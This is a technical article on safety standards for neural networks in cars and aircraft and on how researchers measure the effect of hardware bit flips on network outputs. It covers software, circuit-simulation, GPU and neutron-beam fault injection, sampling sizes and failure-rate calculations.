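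ISO/IEC (2024) also recommend a supervisor, often a conventional program, that takes over when the AI does something unsafe. A conventional program is attractive because engineers can develop it to the existing standards. But a simple program cannot always judge a complex decision, and a human supervisor may make matters worse. In one of their examples, a driver takes over from an automated car because it is going unusually slowly, not knowing that it slowed down because of black ice. ISO/IEC also caution that explanations of a network's decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate.

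TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will turn parts of this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for part 1, engineers are to use it with the applicable functional-safety standards. Its published scope lists properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, but mentions neither failure rates nor hardware faults. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

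### One failure per 10,000 hours

A new project may give the car industry a shared maximum failure rate for automated driving. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported in September that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on an international standard for automotive AI safety. Chinese and American experts lead the project, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a failure rate for automated driving of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers are to divide this rate among the AI subsystems for different scenarios, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing.

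One incident per 10,000 hours equals 100,000 FIT, which is 10,000 times the PMHF target for ASIL D. But the PMHF covers only random hardware failures, whereas the standard, as Li Bo describes it, also covers system failures and insufficient AI performance, so the network's own mistakes probably count towards the 100,000 FIT. Hardware that just met the ASIL D target would then use one ten-thousandth of the allowance.

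The announcement does not define an incident. Since 10,000 hours is roughly the operating life of a car, each car would have about one on average. That would be a lax limit for serious crashes but a demanding one if every missed or falsely detected object counted. If the limit were split equally among four subsystems, any of which could cause an incident, each could fail only once per 40,000 hours. The project has only just begun, so the figure may change before publication. The planned standard also includes requirements for hardware safety.

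### Aircraft networks up to level C

The main new document for aircraft is *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint draft by two standards bodies, the American SAE International (ARP6983) and the European EUROCAE (ED-324). Its first issue covers only networks that engineers train with supervised learning and that do not go on learning in service, so the weights on the aircraft are the ones the engineers tested. It also goes no higher than level C, the level for failures that would, for example, significantly increase the crew's workload. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it if the safety assessment of an aircraft function demands level A or B from the network, as it does when the network's error could by itself cause a catastrophe.

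The development process is shaped like a W. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the network, prepare the data, train the network and verify it. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's computer under the existing standards, DO-178C and DO-254. The network may change between the two, because engineers usually train it on large computers and the aircraft's smaller chip may, for example, store the weights with fewer bits. They must therefore show that the installed network still performs as the trained one did. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that checking the software or hardware separately is not enough, so engineers have to make this comparison on the integrated system. The comparison can reveal a conversion error that is present in every copy, but it can't detect faults that occur later in a single aircraft, such as a flipped bit.

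Under the draft, a network's performance requirements come from the aircraft system that uses it, and there is no general error rate for networks. SAE International & EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, but they also treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two descriptions are compatible if "correct" means the network stays within its permitted error rate.

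ED-324 has not been published yet. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has already adopted the main idea under the name "learning assurance". This is planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The evidence includes checks on data quality, tests on independent data and quantified limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. For example, if a network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, its error rate on similar images is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At 30 images per second,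 that limit allows up to 32 errors per hour, and it doesn't hold for images unlike those in the test.

At first, EASA will accept only supervised networks trained before deployment, and none at level A or B. It consulted on general specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025, and by September 2026 it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

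The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to approve a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, the lowest level with any software objectives, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished network. The FAA has named six characteristics on which it wants evidence, including the expected error, the completeness of the data and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. None of the six concerns a change in the weights.

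### Does an AI chip need fault evidence of its own?

Most of these documents leave random hardware failures to the older standards. ISO 21448 covers systems without faults, so a bit flip in a stored weight in a car falls under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 covers random hardware errors in AI elements, but it builds on ISO 26262, whose hardware metrics (SPFM, LFM and PMHF) still apply. In aviation, SAE International & EUROCAE treat the graphics processors, memories, sensors and data links that support a network as "random hardware", so their failures enter the safety assessment like those of other electronics.

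Salay and colleagues point out that some faults only appear to be specific to neural networks. For example, a connection that changes at random in a running network is a conventional fault in the underlying system. They also argue that a faulty network fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the existing failure analysis applies. Memory that corrects flipped bits works equally well whether it holds a network's weights or a table of engine temperatures. A manufacturer that counts every uncorrected flip as dangerous doesn't need to know how the network would have reacted.

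Aviation's treatment of radiation shows how far this approach can go. European certification guidance has manufacturers consider bit flips from atmospheric radiation in their safety assessments. The standard IEC 62396 supplies a reference level of about 6,000 energetic neutrons per square centimetre per hour, for 40,000 feet and a latitude of 45 degrees. Suppose each memory bit presents a target of 10^-13 square centimetres, an assumed value. The 282 million bits of Tiny YOLO's weights would then flip at a rate of

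6,000 × 282,000,000 × 10^-13 ≈ 0.17 per hour,

or about once every six hours. A failure that would justify level C may occur at most about once per 100,000 flight hours. If every flip counted as such a failure, the memory would have to correct at least 99.994% of them. Error-correcting memory can do this when the flips are isolated. Protecting the latches and adders inside an accelerator is harder, because memory correction does not cover them. There, a manufacturer may want to argue that many faults never change the answer.

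That argument needs evidence about the network. For the accelerator with 500 FIT, the share of harmless faults decided whether the design met the SPFM target for ASIL D. A default share for ordinary digital logic is a weak basis for that decision, because the actual share depends on the network's weights, number format and input images. Safety mechanisms specific to the network also need such evidence. To find the diagnostic coverage of a program that flags implausible detections, engineers have to corrupt the network and count how many of the resulting errors the program catches.

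TR 5469 partly supports this second view. It lists vulnerability to random hardware failures as a testing topic and protection of data and parameters as a measure. ISO/IEC also warn that hardware failures may noticeably change a model's output. But this is only guidance, and it sets no threshold for passing.

An accelerator may also have no hardware target. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, report that many components used for early image processing, including AI accelerators, are rated only quality management (QM), which is below ASIL A. They examine a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Wrongly activating it rates as QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but their ISO 21448 analysis finds a hazard that could cause severe injuries. They trace the hazard to a flaw in what the network has learned.

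A flipped weight could also activate the function wrongly. The ISO 21448 analysis would not cover that cause, and no SPFM or PMHF target would apply under the QM rating. This is acceptable if the rating is right. But according to the ASIL table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the severity and controllability in their example give QM only if the dangerous situation is rare. If the situation were common, the rating would rise to ASIL A or B.

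Whether an AI chip needs its own fault evidence depends mainly on what the manufacturer claims. Existing hardware rules are enough if the design meets its target even when every undetected fault is counted as dangerous. A manufacturer that counts some faults as harmless because the network tolerates them should have to show this for that network on that chip, and repeat at least part of the work after an update. Ullrich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. Fault-injection results depend on the same weights.

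## How do researchers measure what a hardware fault does to a network?

Researchers can inject a fault into the network's software, a simulated circuit or a running chip, or they can expose a chip to a neutron beam to cause faults. These methods differ greatly in cost and can give very different results for the same network.

### Flipping bits in software

The method that needs the least equipment uses only the trained network and an ordinary computer. A tool such as PyTorchFI or TensorFI, each of which extends a popular machine-learning library, first runs the network on a set of test images and stores its outputs. The tool then flips one bit in a randomly chosen weight, runs the images again and records which outputs changed. It restores the bit before picking the next one. To corrupt an activation, the tool must change the value during a run, just after the network computes it.

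This works even for large networks, and it shows which layers and bits are sensitive. But the software contains no latches, buffers or control logic. In the toy network, a flipped kernel weight spoils all 900 sums that use it. On an accelerator, the flip may hit a latch that supplies the weight for only 16 multiplications, so at most 16 sums are wrong. The software also can't reproduce a flip in the control logic, which could stop the computation.

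### Simulating the circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit at register-transfer level (RTL) by listing its registers, which each store a few bits, and the logic that updates them at every clock tick. Researchers run this description in a simulator, flip a chosen bit in a chosen register at a chosen tick, and let the simulation continue. The result reflects how long the chip would have kept the wrong bit, how many multiplications would have used it, and whether the register was in use.

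The drawback of simulation is that it is slow. According to Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (2021), simulating a seven-layer network processing one image can take about 25 minutes. At that speed, a typical experiment of 9,600 injections would take one computer more than five months. In *Thales* (2022), Tyagi, Gan and colleagues flipped every bit at every clock cycle for a single small layer, which took 2.6 billion simulations and 216,000 processor-hours.

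To simulate faults in a chip's circuitry, researchers need its register-transfer level (RTL) description. Makers of commercial chips rarely publish theirs, so many studies use open designs. Researchers also have to measure how often particles flip bits, because they can't get that rate from a simulation.

### Injecting faults into a running chip

Many developers run networks on graphics processors (GPUs), and several tools can flip a bit in a GPU's registers while a program runs. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022) compare these tools in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*. GPU-Qin works through a debugger and slows the program about a hundredfold. SASSIFI, from the chip maker Nvidia, slows it about fivefold, but one run of the object detector YOLO V3 still took more than 15 minutes. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, researchers can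 also flip bits in the memory that defines the circuits. This may change how a multiplier works rather than the numbers it multiplies.

These experiments show error patterns that simple software injection misses. When Bolchini's team injected single bit flips into one convolution of YOLO V3, 57% of the corrupted outputs contained more than one wrong number. The wrong numbers often lay in regular lines, because a GPU computes many outputs together. The team stored these patterns and replayed them in software. The replay reproduced SASSIFI's results with about 99% accuracy and ran about six times as fast.

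However, the GPU tools reach only the registers that programs can use, not the scheduling circuits or other internal parts, so using a real chip does not guarantee a more realistic experiment. Ruospo and colleagues rate the precision of such methods as low to medium, the same as software injection and lower than RTL simulation. They also note that FPGA results vary between individual devices and with temperature.

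### Exposing a chip to neutrons

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and these cause many of the soft errors in chips on the ground. At sea level, about 13 energetic neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, too few for a practical test. The ChipIr facility in Britain therefore fires protons at a tungsten target, which releases neutrons with a range of energies similar to those in the atmosphere, as *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) describes. In the experiments reported in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. One hour in that beam exposes a chip to as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

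Researchers place the board in the beam and control it from a computer outside. That computer starts the network, compares each output with the fault-free one and switches the power off and on if the board stops responding. For the 2022 fault model, researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs because at higher rates two neutrons might corrupt the same run, which almost never happens in normal use.

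The total number of neutrons per square centimetre during the test is the fluence. Two formulas turn the error count into a failure rate:

cross-section = errors / fluence

FIT = cross-section × natural flux × 10^9.

Suppose a chip gives 50 wrong answers at a fluence of 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, which takes about eight hours at ChipIr. Its cross-section is 50 / 10^11 = 5 × 10^-10 square centimetres. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) explains the cross-section as the area of circuit that produces an error when a particle hits it. At 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the failure rate is 5 × 10^-10 × 13 × 10^9 = 6.5 FIT (failures per 10^9 hours). At the aviation reference level of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, it would be 3,000 FIT.

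With only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the count runs from about 37 to 66, so the true rate at sea level could lie between 4.8 and 8.6 FIT. Even a test with no errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Under the method Texas Instruments (2024) uses for its radiation tests, zero errors at the same fluence would still give an upper limit of about 0.5 FIT.

Beam time therefore limits what researchers can test, because each additional network, number format or protection method needs more hours in the beam. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a test of a small digit-recognition network on FPGAs. It was a spiking network, whose units exchange pulses instead of ordinary numbers. In one configuration, 21 passes through 6,000 images took just over seven hours, and in another, six passes through 60,000 images took nearly 28 hours.

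The beam strikes control logic and undocumented circuits along with everything else, so Ruospo and colleagues rate this method highest in both precision and cost. But researchers usually observe only the final output and can't tell which circuit the neutron hit. They also learn little about wear and ageing from a neutron test. The formulas above count only energetic neutrons, but *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) notes that slow neutrons can cause errors too, though usually fewer.

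### How many faults are enough?

Nobody can flip every bit of a large network on every image, so researchers inject a random sample. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), give the usual formula for its size:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))).

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error and p is the expected share of faults that change the answer. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Researchers don't know p in advance, so they normally use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. When N is very large, the formula reduces to

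n = t² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600

for a margin of one percentage point. The size of the network hardly matters. The toy network has 3,672 weights, or 117,504 bits, and needs about 8,900 injections, while Tiny YOLO needs 9,600 for its 282 million bits.

A margin of one percentage point can still be too wide when few faults change the answer. If only 0.5% do, a sample of 9,600 will contain about 48 such faults. The margin then narrows to about 0.14 points, which is still more than a quarter of the measured rate.

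The formula also assumes that every injection has the same chance of changing the answer. This holds for random draws from the whole network, so the sample gives a sound overall rate, but not a sound rate for each layer. In the 2023 study, a sample of 16,625 faults from ResNet-20, sized for 99% confidence, included only 27 in the first layer.

Ruospo and colleagues checked this against the results of injecting every fault. They injected every possible stuck bit into the weights of two networks, one at a time, and ran 10,000 small photographs through the network for each fault. ResNet-20's 17.2 million faults took 37 days on one GPU, and MobileNetV2's 141 million took 54 days. They then compared four ways of sampling the faults. The first draws from the whole network, the second applies the formula to each layer, and the third applies it to each bit position in each layer. The fourth, "data-aware"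 sampling, works like the third but uses a value of p below 0.5 for bits that barely change a weight.

| Sampling | ResNet-20: faults injected | Average error margin per layer | MobileNetV2: faults injected | Average error margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57% | 16,639 | 3.28% |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19% | 838,988 | 0.01% |
| Each bit position | 4,885,760 | 0.06% | 14,894,400 | 0.001% |
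| Data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08% | 778,951 | 0.008% |

Sampling the whole network missed the target of 1% per layer, while data-aware sampling met it with about 1% of the possible faults. This is good evidence for data-aware sampling, but only for stuck bits in 32-bit floating-point weights. The choice of fault also affects the share of faults that prove harmful. Half of the faults in the exhaustive campaigns could not change anything because they fixed a bit at the value it already had, so flipping every bit instead would have doubled that share.

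Engineers use a different calculation for a safety mechanism, because they want to show that its coverage, the share of dangerous faults it detects, is very high. Suppose the mechanism detects all n dangerous faults injected. If its true coverage were 99%, the chance of this would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Detecting all 299 faults therefore supports a claim of at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. If the mechanism misses one fault, the same claim requires 473 injected faults in total.

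The 300 test faults must be ones that would be dangerous without the mechanism. If only 2% of random flips change the answer, finding 300 such faults takes about 15,000 flips. The mix of fault types must also match the real failure rates. In the earlier accelerator with 500 FIT, soft errors made up 200 of the 300 FIT of dangerous failures, so about two thirds of the test faults should be soft errors. Testing with 300 flipped weights alone would not measure the mechanism's coverage of stuck circuits.

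### Faster methods that keep the hardware in view

Newer tools try to combine the speed of software with the realism of a circuit simulation. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) works out from a chip's block diagram which outputs a bit flip in each type of register would corrupt, then corrupts those outputs in software. In NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, a flip in a weight register next to the multipliers affects up to 16 outputs, while a flip in a weight on its way into the on-chip buffer affects every output that uses that weight. Some registers control a whole layer, for example by storing its dimensions, and FIdelity counts every flip in one of these as a failure if the register is in use.

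The researchers tested these rules against 60,000 RTL simulations. In all 8,262 cases where a flip in a data register corrupted a layer's output, FIdelity produced the same wrong numbers as the simulation. It slightly overestimated the harm from flips in the registers that control a whole layer, because about 9.5% of those flips were harmless. FIdelity ran more than 10,000 times as fast as RTL simulation.

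*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates the real circuit only where and when the fault occurs. The tool is for systolic arrays, which are grids of processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. The network runs in ordinary software up to the chosen layer. The tool then sends one small block of multiplications to an RTL simulation of the array, flips a bit there and returns the result to the software, which finishes the run. Simulating the first layer of the network ResNet50 on an 8-by-8 array took 5.9 seconds, compared with an hour and 16 minutes for the complete chip. Across five array sizes, the average speed-up was 569-fold, and injecting faults took only 6% longer than in software alone. The tool leaves out the accelerator's memories and the main processor.

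The two studies seem to contradict each other about simple software injection. It underestimates the failure rate by up to 25 times according to He and colleagues, but overestimates vulnerability by about five times according to Tonetto and colleagues. In the ENFOR-SA experiments, an average of 2.98% of software flips changed the network's answer, compared with 0.55% of flips in the simulated array. The gap was especially large for the two vision transformers among the ten networks. For the eight CNNs alone, the averages were 1.36% and 0.47%, a factor of about three.

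The results probably differ because the studies count different things. FIdelity covers the registers that control a whole layer and counts crashes as failures. ENFOR-SA injects faults only into the array and counts only changed answers. Software injection omits the control logic, which makes a chip look safer than it is, but it also omits masking in the hardware, which makes the chip look more vulnerable. Which omission has the larger effect depends on the chip and on what counts as a failure.

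In *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) replace most injections with calculation. They find how large an error in a layer's output must be to change the network's answer, then calculate how many of the possible bit flips would cause an error that large. Their estimates differed by an average of 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points from the results of exhaustive injection into 15% of the channels (the separate maps a layer produces) of six CNNs. A faster version, which examines only a sample of each network, needed 15 to 27 times fewer runs than data-aware sampling and took 9 to 46 minutes per network. The method is useful for comparing designs, but if only 2% of flips change the answer, an error of 0.9 percentage points is nearly half the result. It also covers only flips in stored 32-bit weights and activations, not faults in the control logic.

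### What counts as a failure?

Even with identical faults, the result depends on how researchers score the outputs. Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025), in *DEAR-CNN*, injected about 16,640 faults into the weights of each of several networks, one at a time, and tested them on 10,000 images. Two of the networks, trained on the same small photographs, compare as follows:

| | ResNet18 | LeNet |
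|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a fault | 93.52% | 79.36% |
| Average accuracy with one fault | 91.24% | 79.07% |
| Changed answers, over all faults and images | 2.46% | 0.34% |
| Faults that changed at least one answer | 826 (5.0%) | 1,158 (7.0%) |

LeNet looks much more robust than ResNet18 when measured by accuracy loss or the share of changed answers, but ResNet18 looks better when measured by the number of faults that changed at least one answer. The rankings differ because a fault that changed any answers in ResNet18 did so on about half of the images on average, while one in LeNet did so on about 5% (the third row divided by the fourth).

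For a soft error that lasts for a single image, the share of changed answers is the more useful measure. A stuck bit stays in the car for thousands of kilometres, so it also matters whether the fault ever changes an answer. The number of faults found to do so depends heavily on the test images. Bellarmino and colleagues found only 496 of ResNet18's 826 harmful faults with 211 random images, but 822 with 211 images that were hard for the network to classify. Testing with a few easy images can therefore make a network look safer than it is.

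Measuring accuracy loss misses faults that replace one wrong answer with another. For object detectors, He and colleagues count a fault as a failure if the precision score changes by more than 10%, or by more than 20% in a second version. The failure rate depends on which threshold they use.

Tyagi and colleagues propose a measure that they call resiliency accuracy, the accuracy to expect given that a soft error has occurred:

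RA = Σ p(j) × A(j).

A(j) is the network's accuracy with a fault at location j, and p(j) is the probability that a given soft error occurs there. Ordinary software tools treat all locations as equally likely. On a chip, however, a layer that takes longer to run is exposed to errors for longer, and if it has few weights, each one spends more time in the registers. In YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolution is about 60 times as likely to have a bit flipped as one in the twelfth. For two networks that were also simulated at register-transfer level, the estimates of resiliency accuracy were within 2% of the simulated values.

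Networks look far more fragile when measured by resiliency accuracy than when tested with a standard software tool. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the measured drop in accuracy from a fault is 0.7 percentage points with the tool and 11.4 points with resiliency accuracy. Most of the difference comes from faults in the control logic, which usually crash the accelerator. Tyagi and colleagues count a crash as an accuracy of zero. But a watchdog timer can detect a crash, so the 11.4-point drop is not a measure of silent data corruption.

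Resiliency accuracy also leaves out how often faults occur. A chip with twice as many registers has about twice as many soft errors, but its resiliency accuracy may be the same. Engineers therefore can't compare the measure with a limit in FIT. Across ten networks, resiliency accuracy correlated strongly with the failure rate (−0.90) when a failure meant losing more than 20% accuracy, but much less strongly (−0.53) when the threshold was 40%.

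## Which faults change a network's answer, and which are absorbed?

Most single bit flips leave a network's answer unchanged, and the harmful ones cluster in a few places. In *A Reliability Study on CNNs for Critical Embedded Systems* (2018), Neggaz, Ribalta and colleagues injected errors into the processing elements and memories of a system running CNNs. The networks tolerated errors in the processing elements fairly well, but temporary faults in the memories caused a "catastrophic degradation of accuracy". A follow-up, *Are CNNs reliable enough for critical applications?*, examined bit flips in the weights to give designers guidelines.

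One likely reason for the difference is that a chip may read a wrong weight from memory many times but uses a wrong product only once. But many memory flips are harmless too, and whether a flip does harm depends mostly on how much it changes the number.

### What a bit is worth

In 2017, Li and colleagues simulated four image classifiers. ConvNet sorts small photographs into ten classes and has three convolutional layers. The other three sort larger photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet have five convolutional layers each, and NiN has twelve. For each of six number formats, the researchers injected 3,000 random bit flips into each latch of a processing element, one flip per run, and counted a corruption whenever the top-ranked class changed.

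The number format greatly affected how often a bit flip changed the network's answer. A fixed-point format has no exponent and reserves some bits for the integer part of a number and the rest for the fraction. In AlexNet, 7.19% of flips changed the answer in a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits, about 240 times the share in a 32-bit format with five.

A single bit position shows why. In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 changed the answer in 26.65% of runs with 21 integer bits, but in only 0.22% with five. If the count starts at zero, this is the highest bit below the sign. It is worth 2^20, or about a million, in the first format and 2^4, or 16, in the second. CaffeNet's correct activations stay below 900 in magnitude, so an error of a million swamps everything else. (In one passage of their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues call these formats floating-point, which is a slip.)

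The low corruption rate alone doesn't make the narrower format a good choice. The format holds only values between −32 and 32, so it must clip some of CaffeNet's correct activations. If clipping causes the same mistake with and without the fault, that mistake doesn't count as a corruption. The researchers recommend choosing a format with just enough range and precision for the network.

In floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. *The impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021) similarly reports that a floating-point LeNet was vulnerable to a single fault in one specific bit position. A shorter exponent limits the damage. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small value by 2^16 in the 16-bit floating-point format and by 2^128 in the 32-bit format. The share of harmful flips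 fell from 1.62% with 32 bits to 0.28% with 16 for NiN, but only from 0.38% to 0.32% for AlexNet.

Li and colleagues also examined the corrupted activations in AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers. Of the faulty values that led to a wrong answer, 80% lay outside the range that the layer produces without faults, compared with fewer than 10% of those that did no harm. When a fault changed the top answer of a network with 1,000 classes, the new answer was usually not among the five that the fault-free network ranked highest.

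### What ReLU, pooling and normalisation absorb

ReLU erases an error if the faulty value and the correct one are both negative. Pooling discards an error in any value that isn't the largest in its block. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, these two steps erased an average of 84% of the faults before the last layer. Of the faults that got through, about 5.5% changed the final ranking. Neither step stops a large positive error, such as the one caused by the flipped exponent bit in the earlier example.

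Bit flips in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely changed the answer. Both networks follow these layers with local response normalisation, which scales each activation according to the activations at the same position in neighbouring maps. This shrinks a huge faulty value. After faults in the first layer, the distance between the faulty and correct activations dropped sharply at the normalisation step. In NiN and ConvNet, which don't have this step, the distance stayed about the same from layer to layer.

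Many newer networks use batch normalisation instead. At run time, it scales and shifts activations by constants set during training. A faulty value doesn't change those constants, so designers can't count on the same protection.

Bit flips in fully connected layers did more harm because such a layer spreads an error to all its outputs at once, and few steps remain to absorb it.

### From 125 FIT of flips to 0.2 or 87 FIT of wrong answers

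To estimate failure rates, Li and colleagues multiplied the rate of bit flips per megabit by the size of each memory and by the share of flips that change the answer. The original Eyeriss chip used an older 65-nanometre process, so they projected it to 16 nanometres, which gave it a global buffer of 784 KB. They assumed 20.49 FIT per megabit:

784 × 8 / 1,024 = 6.125 megabits

6.125 × 20.49 ≈ 125 FIT.

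At this rate, a bit somewhere in the buffer flips about once every eight million hours. These flips changed the answer 0.16% of the time with AlexNet, for a failure rate of 0.20 FIT, and 69.70% of the time with ConvNet, for a failure rate of 87 FIT. The table also shows the small weight memories inside the processing elements. All values are for a 16-bit fixed-point format with five integer bits.

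| Network | Convolutional layers | Global buffer: harmful flips | Global buffer: FIT | Weight memories: harmful flips | Weight memories: FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 3 | 69.70% | 87.47 | 66.37% | 62.74 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 0.16% | 0.20 | 3.17% | 3.00 |
| CaffeNet | 5 | 0.07% | 0.09 | 2.87% | 2.71 |
| NiN | 12 | 0.03% | 0.04 | 4.13% | 3.90 |

Across all of Eyeriss's on-chip memories, ConvNet has a failure rate of about 157 FIT, while each of the other three networks stays below 4. In these figures, only ConvNet supports the warning that an unprotected Eyeriss can far exceed 10 FIT, and ConvNet is a small network that would not be used to drive a car.

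Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's fragility to its few layers and lack of normalisation. The number format probably contributes too, because its highest integer bit is worth 16, while the correct activations in ConvNet's first layer stay within about ±1.5. Even so, 69.70% is surprisingly high. If all flips in the 11 highest of the 16 bits changed the answer and no others did, the share would be slightly lower, and the lowest of those 11 bits is worth only 1/32. Later experiments on other shallow networks found far smaller shares, so the 87 FIT is weak evidence about shallow networks in general.

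Li and colleagues based their estimate on a flip rate extrapolated from measurements on 28-nanometre memory, and they assumed one flip at a time and no error correction. They calculated the share of harmful flips using only flips that reached data in use, but applied that share to every bit in the memory. This overestimates the failure rate whenever part of the memory is idle.

The size of the weight memories is also uncertain. The paper lists 1,344 processing elements with 3.52 KB of weight memory each. That would give 757 FIT of bit flips and, for AlexNet, 24 FIT of wrong answers, well above 10 FIT. The published 3.00 FIT fits a memory one eighth as large. The smaller size is more plausible, because at the listed size the weight memories would be about 80 times as large as on the original chip, while the global buffer would be only eight times as large.

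### Networks with 8-bit numbers

Many embedded chips now store weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Flipping one bit of a stored integer changes it by at most 128, about half of the format's range, so it can't cause the enormous errors that a flip can cause in a floating-point number.

*Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports an unusually large test of an 8-bit LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers injected about 82,000 single-bit flips for each of 10,000 images, one per run, for a total of 825 million runs. The network's answer stayed the same in 99.85% of runs, and its accuracy fell from 98.05% to 97.99%.

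Accuracy fell so little partly because some flips corrected mistakes. A flip turned a right answer into a wrong one in 0.10% of runs and a wrong answer into a right one in 0.04%. In another 0.01%, it replaced one wrong answer with another. Comparing answers with those of the fault-free run would count all three as corruptions, while comparing accuracies lets the first two partly cancel out.

Flips in the weights changed only about 0.03% of answers, compared with 0.29% for flips in the activations between layers. The most sensitive bits were the 80 that hold the network's ten final scores. With a flip there, 12.23% of answers were wrong, compared with 1.95% without faults. The researchers sampled small groups of data like this one more heavily than large ones, so a flip chosen uniformly at random from all the network's bits would do harm even less often than the overall figure suggests.

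Outside the input image, about 60% of the harmful flips went from 1 to 0, contrary to the usual rule that most harmful flips go from 0 to 1. The researchers traced this largely to the program's version of ReLU, which replaces low values with −128 instead of 0. In the usual binary code for signed integers, −128 is 10000000, so flipping its first bit from 1 to 0 gives 0. In this network 0 is a medium-strength activation, so the flip makes the next layer respond to a pattern that isn't in the image. A protection method that assumes only flips from 0 to 1 are dangerous would miss these faults.

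Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, found a similar effect of the activation function in a network that classifies traffic signs. Bit flips in the results of additions did more harm than bit flips in the results of multiplications, although the network had fewer additions. Its activation function handles positive and negative inputs separately and then adds the two results, and an error in that addition goes straight to the next layer. Two programs that compute the same function in different steps can therefore be vulnerable to errors in different operations.

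Shorter number formats gave faulty results more often in one neutron-beam experiment, though this may not mean they are riskier. In *Investigating the Impact of Radiation-Induced Soft Errors*, Luza, Söderström and colleagues (2020) irradiated an external memory that held LeNet's weights and image data, and ran the network on batches of 2,000 images in three number formats. None of the 20 batches with 32-bit floating-point numbers gave faulty results, but two of 24 with 16-bit integers and four of 23 with 8-bit integers did.

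These numbers are too small to support a conclusion about the formats. If 32-bit and 8-bit batches were equally likely to fail, all four failures would fall among the 8-bit batches about 7% of the time. At least three of the four came from corrupted program variables or output data, so the precision of the weights doesn't explain them. In one case, an error in a loop counter kept the program running past the last image. Another faulty batch, with 16-bit integers, had a success rate of only 0.69%. The same memory also had block errors that affected up to 2,048 consecutive addresses at once, which experiments with single flips don't represent.

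### Inside an 8-bit pipeline

An accelerator that stores 8-bit numbers needs wider registers for its sums, because the product of two 8-bit integers can reach 16,384 and a layer may add hundreds of these products. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated bit flips in each group of registers in a systolic array and the circuits behind it. The array uses 8-bit registers for weights and activations and 32-bit registers for partial sums. Below each column, a 32-bit accumulator collects the sums when a calculation is too large for the array.

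Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the answer. The 32-bit accumulators were the most sensitive:

| Network and images | Accuracy without a fault | Highest share of accumulator flips that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

The high bits of an accumulator represent values far larger than any normal sum. A thousand products add up to at most 16 million, but a flip in bit 29 changes the sum by 537 million. The chip later scales the result and clips it to 8 bits, so the corrupted sum becomes the largest or smallest 8-bit value. Clipping limits the damage, but an extreme value can still outweigh the correct ones, especially close to the network's output. Accumulators also hold a sum for many clock cycles, which gives a flip more time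 to occur before the chip uses the value.

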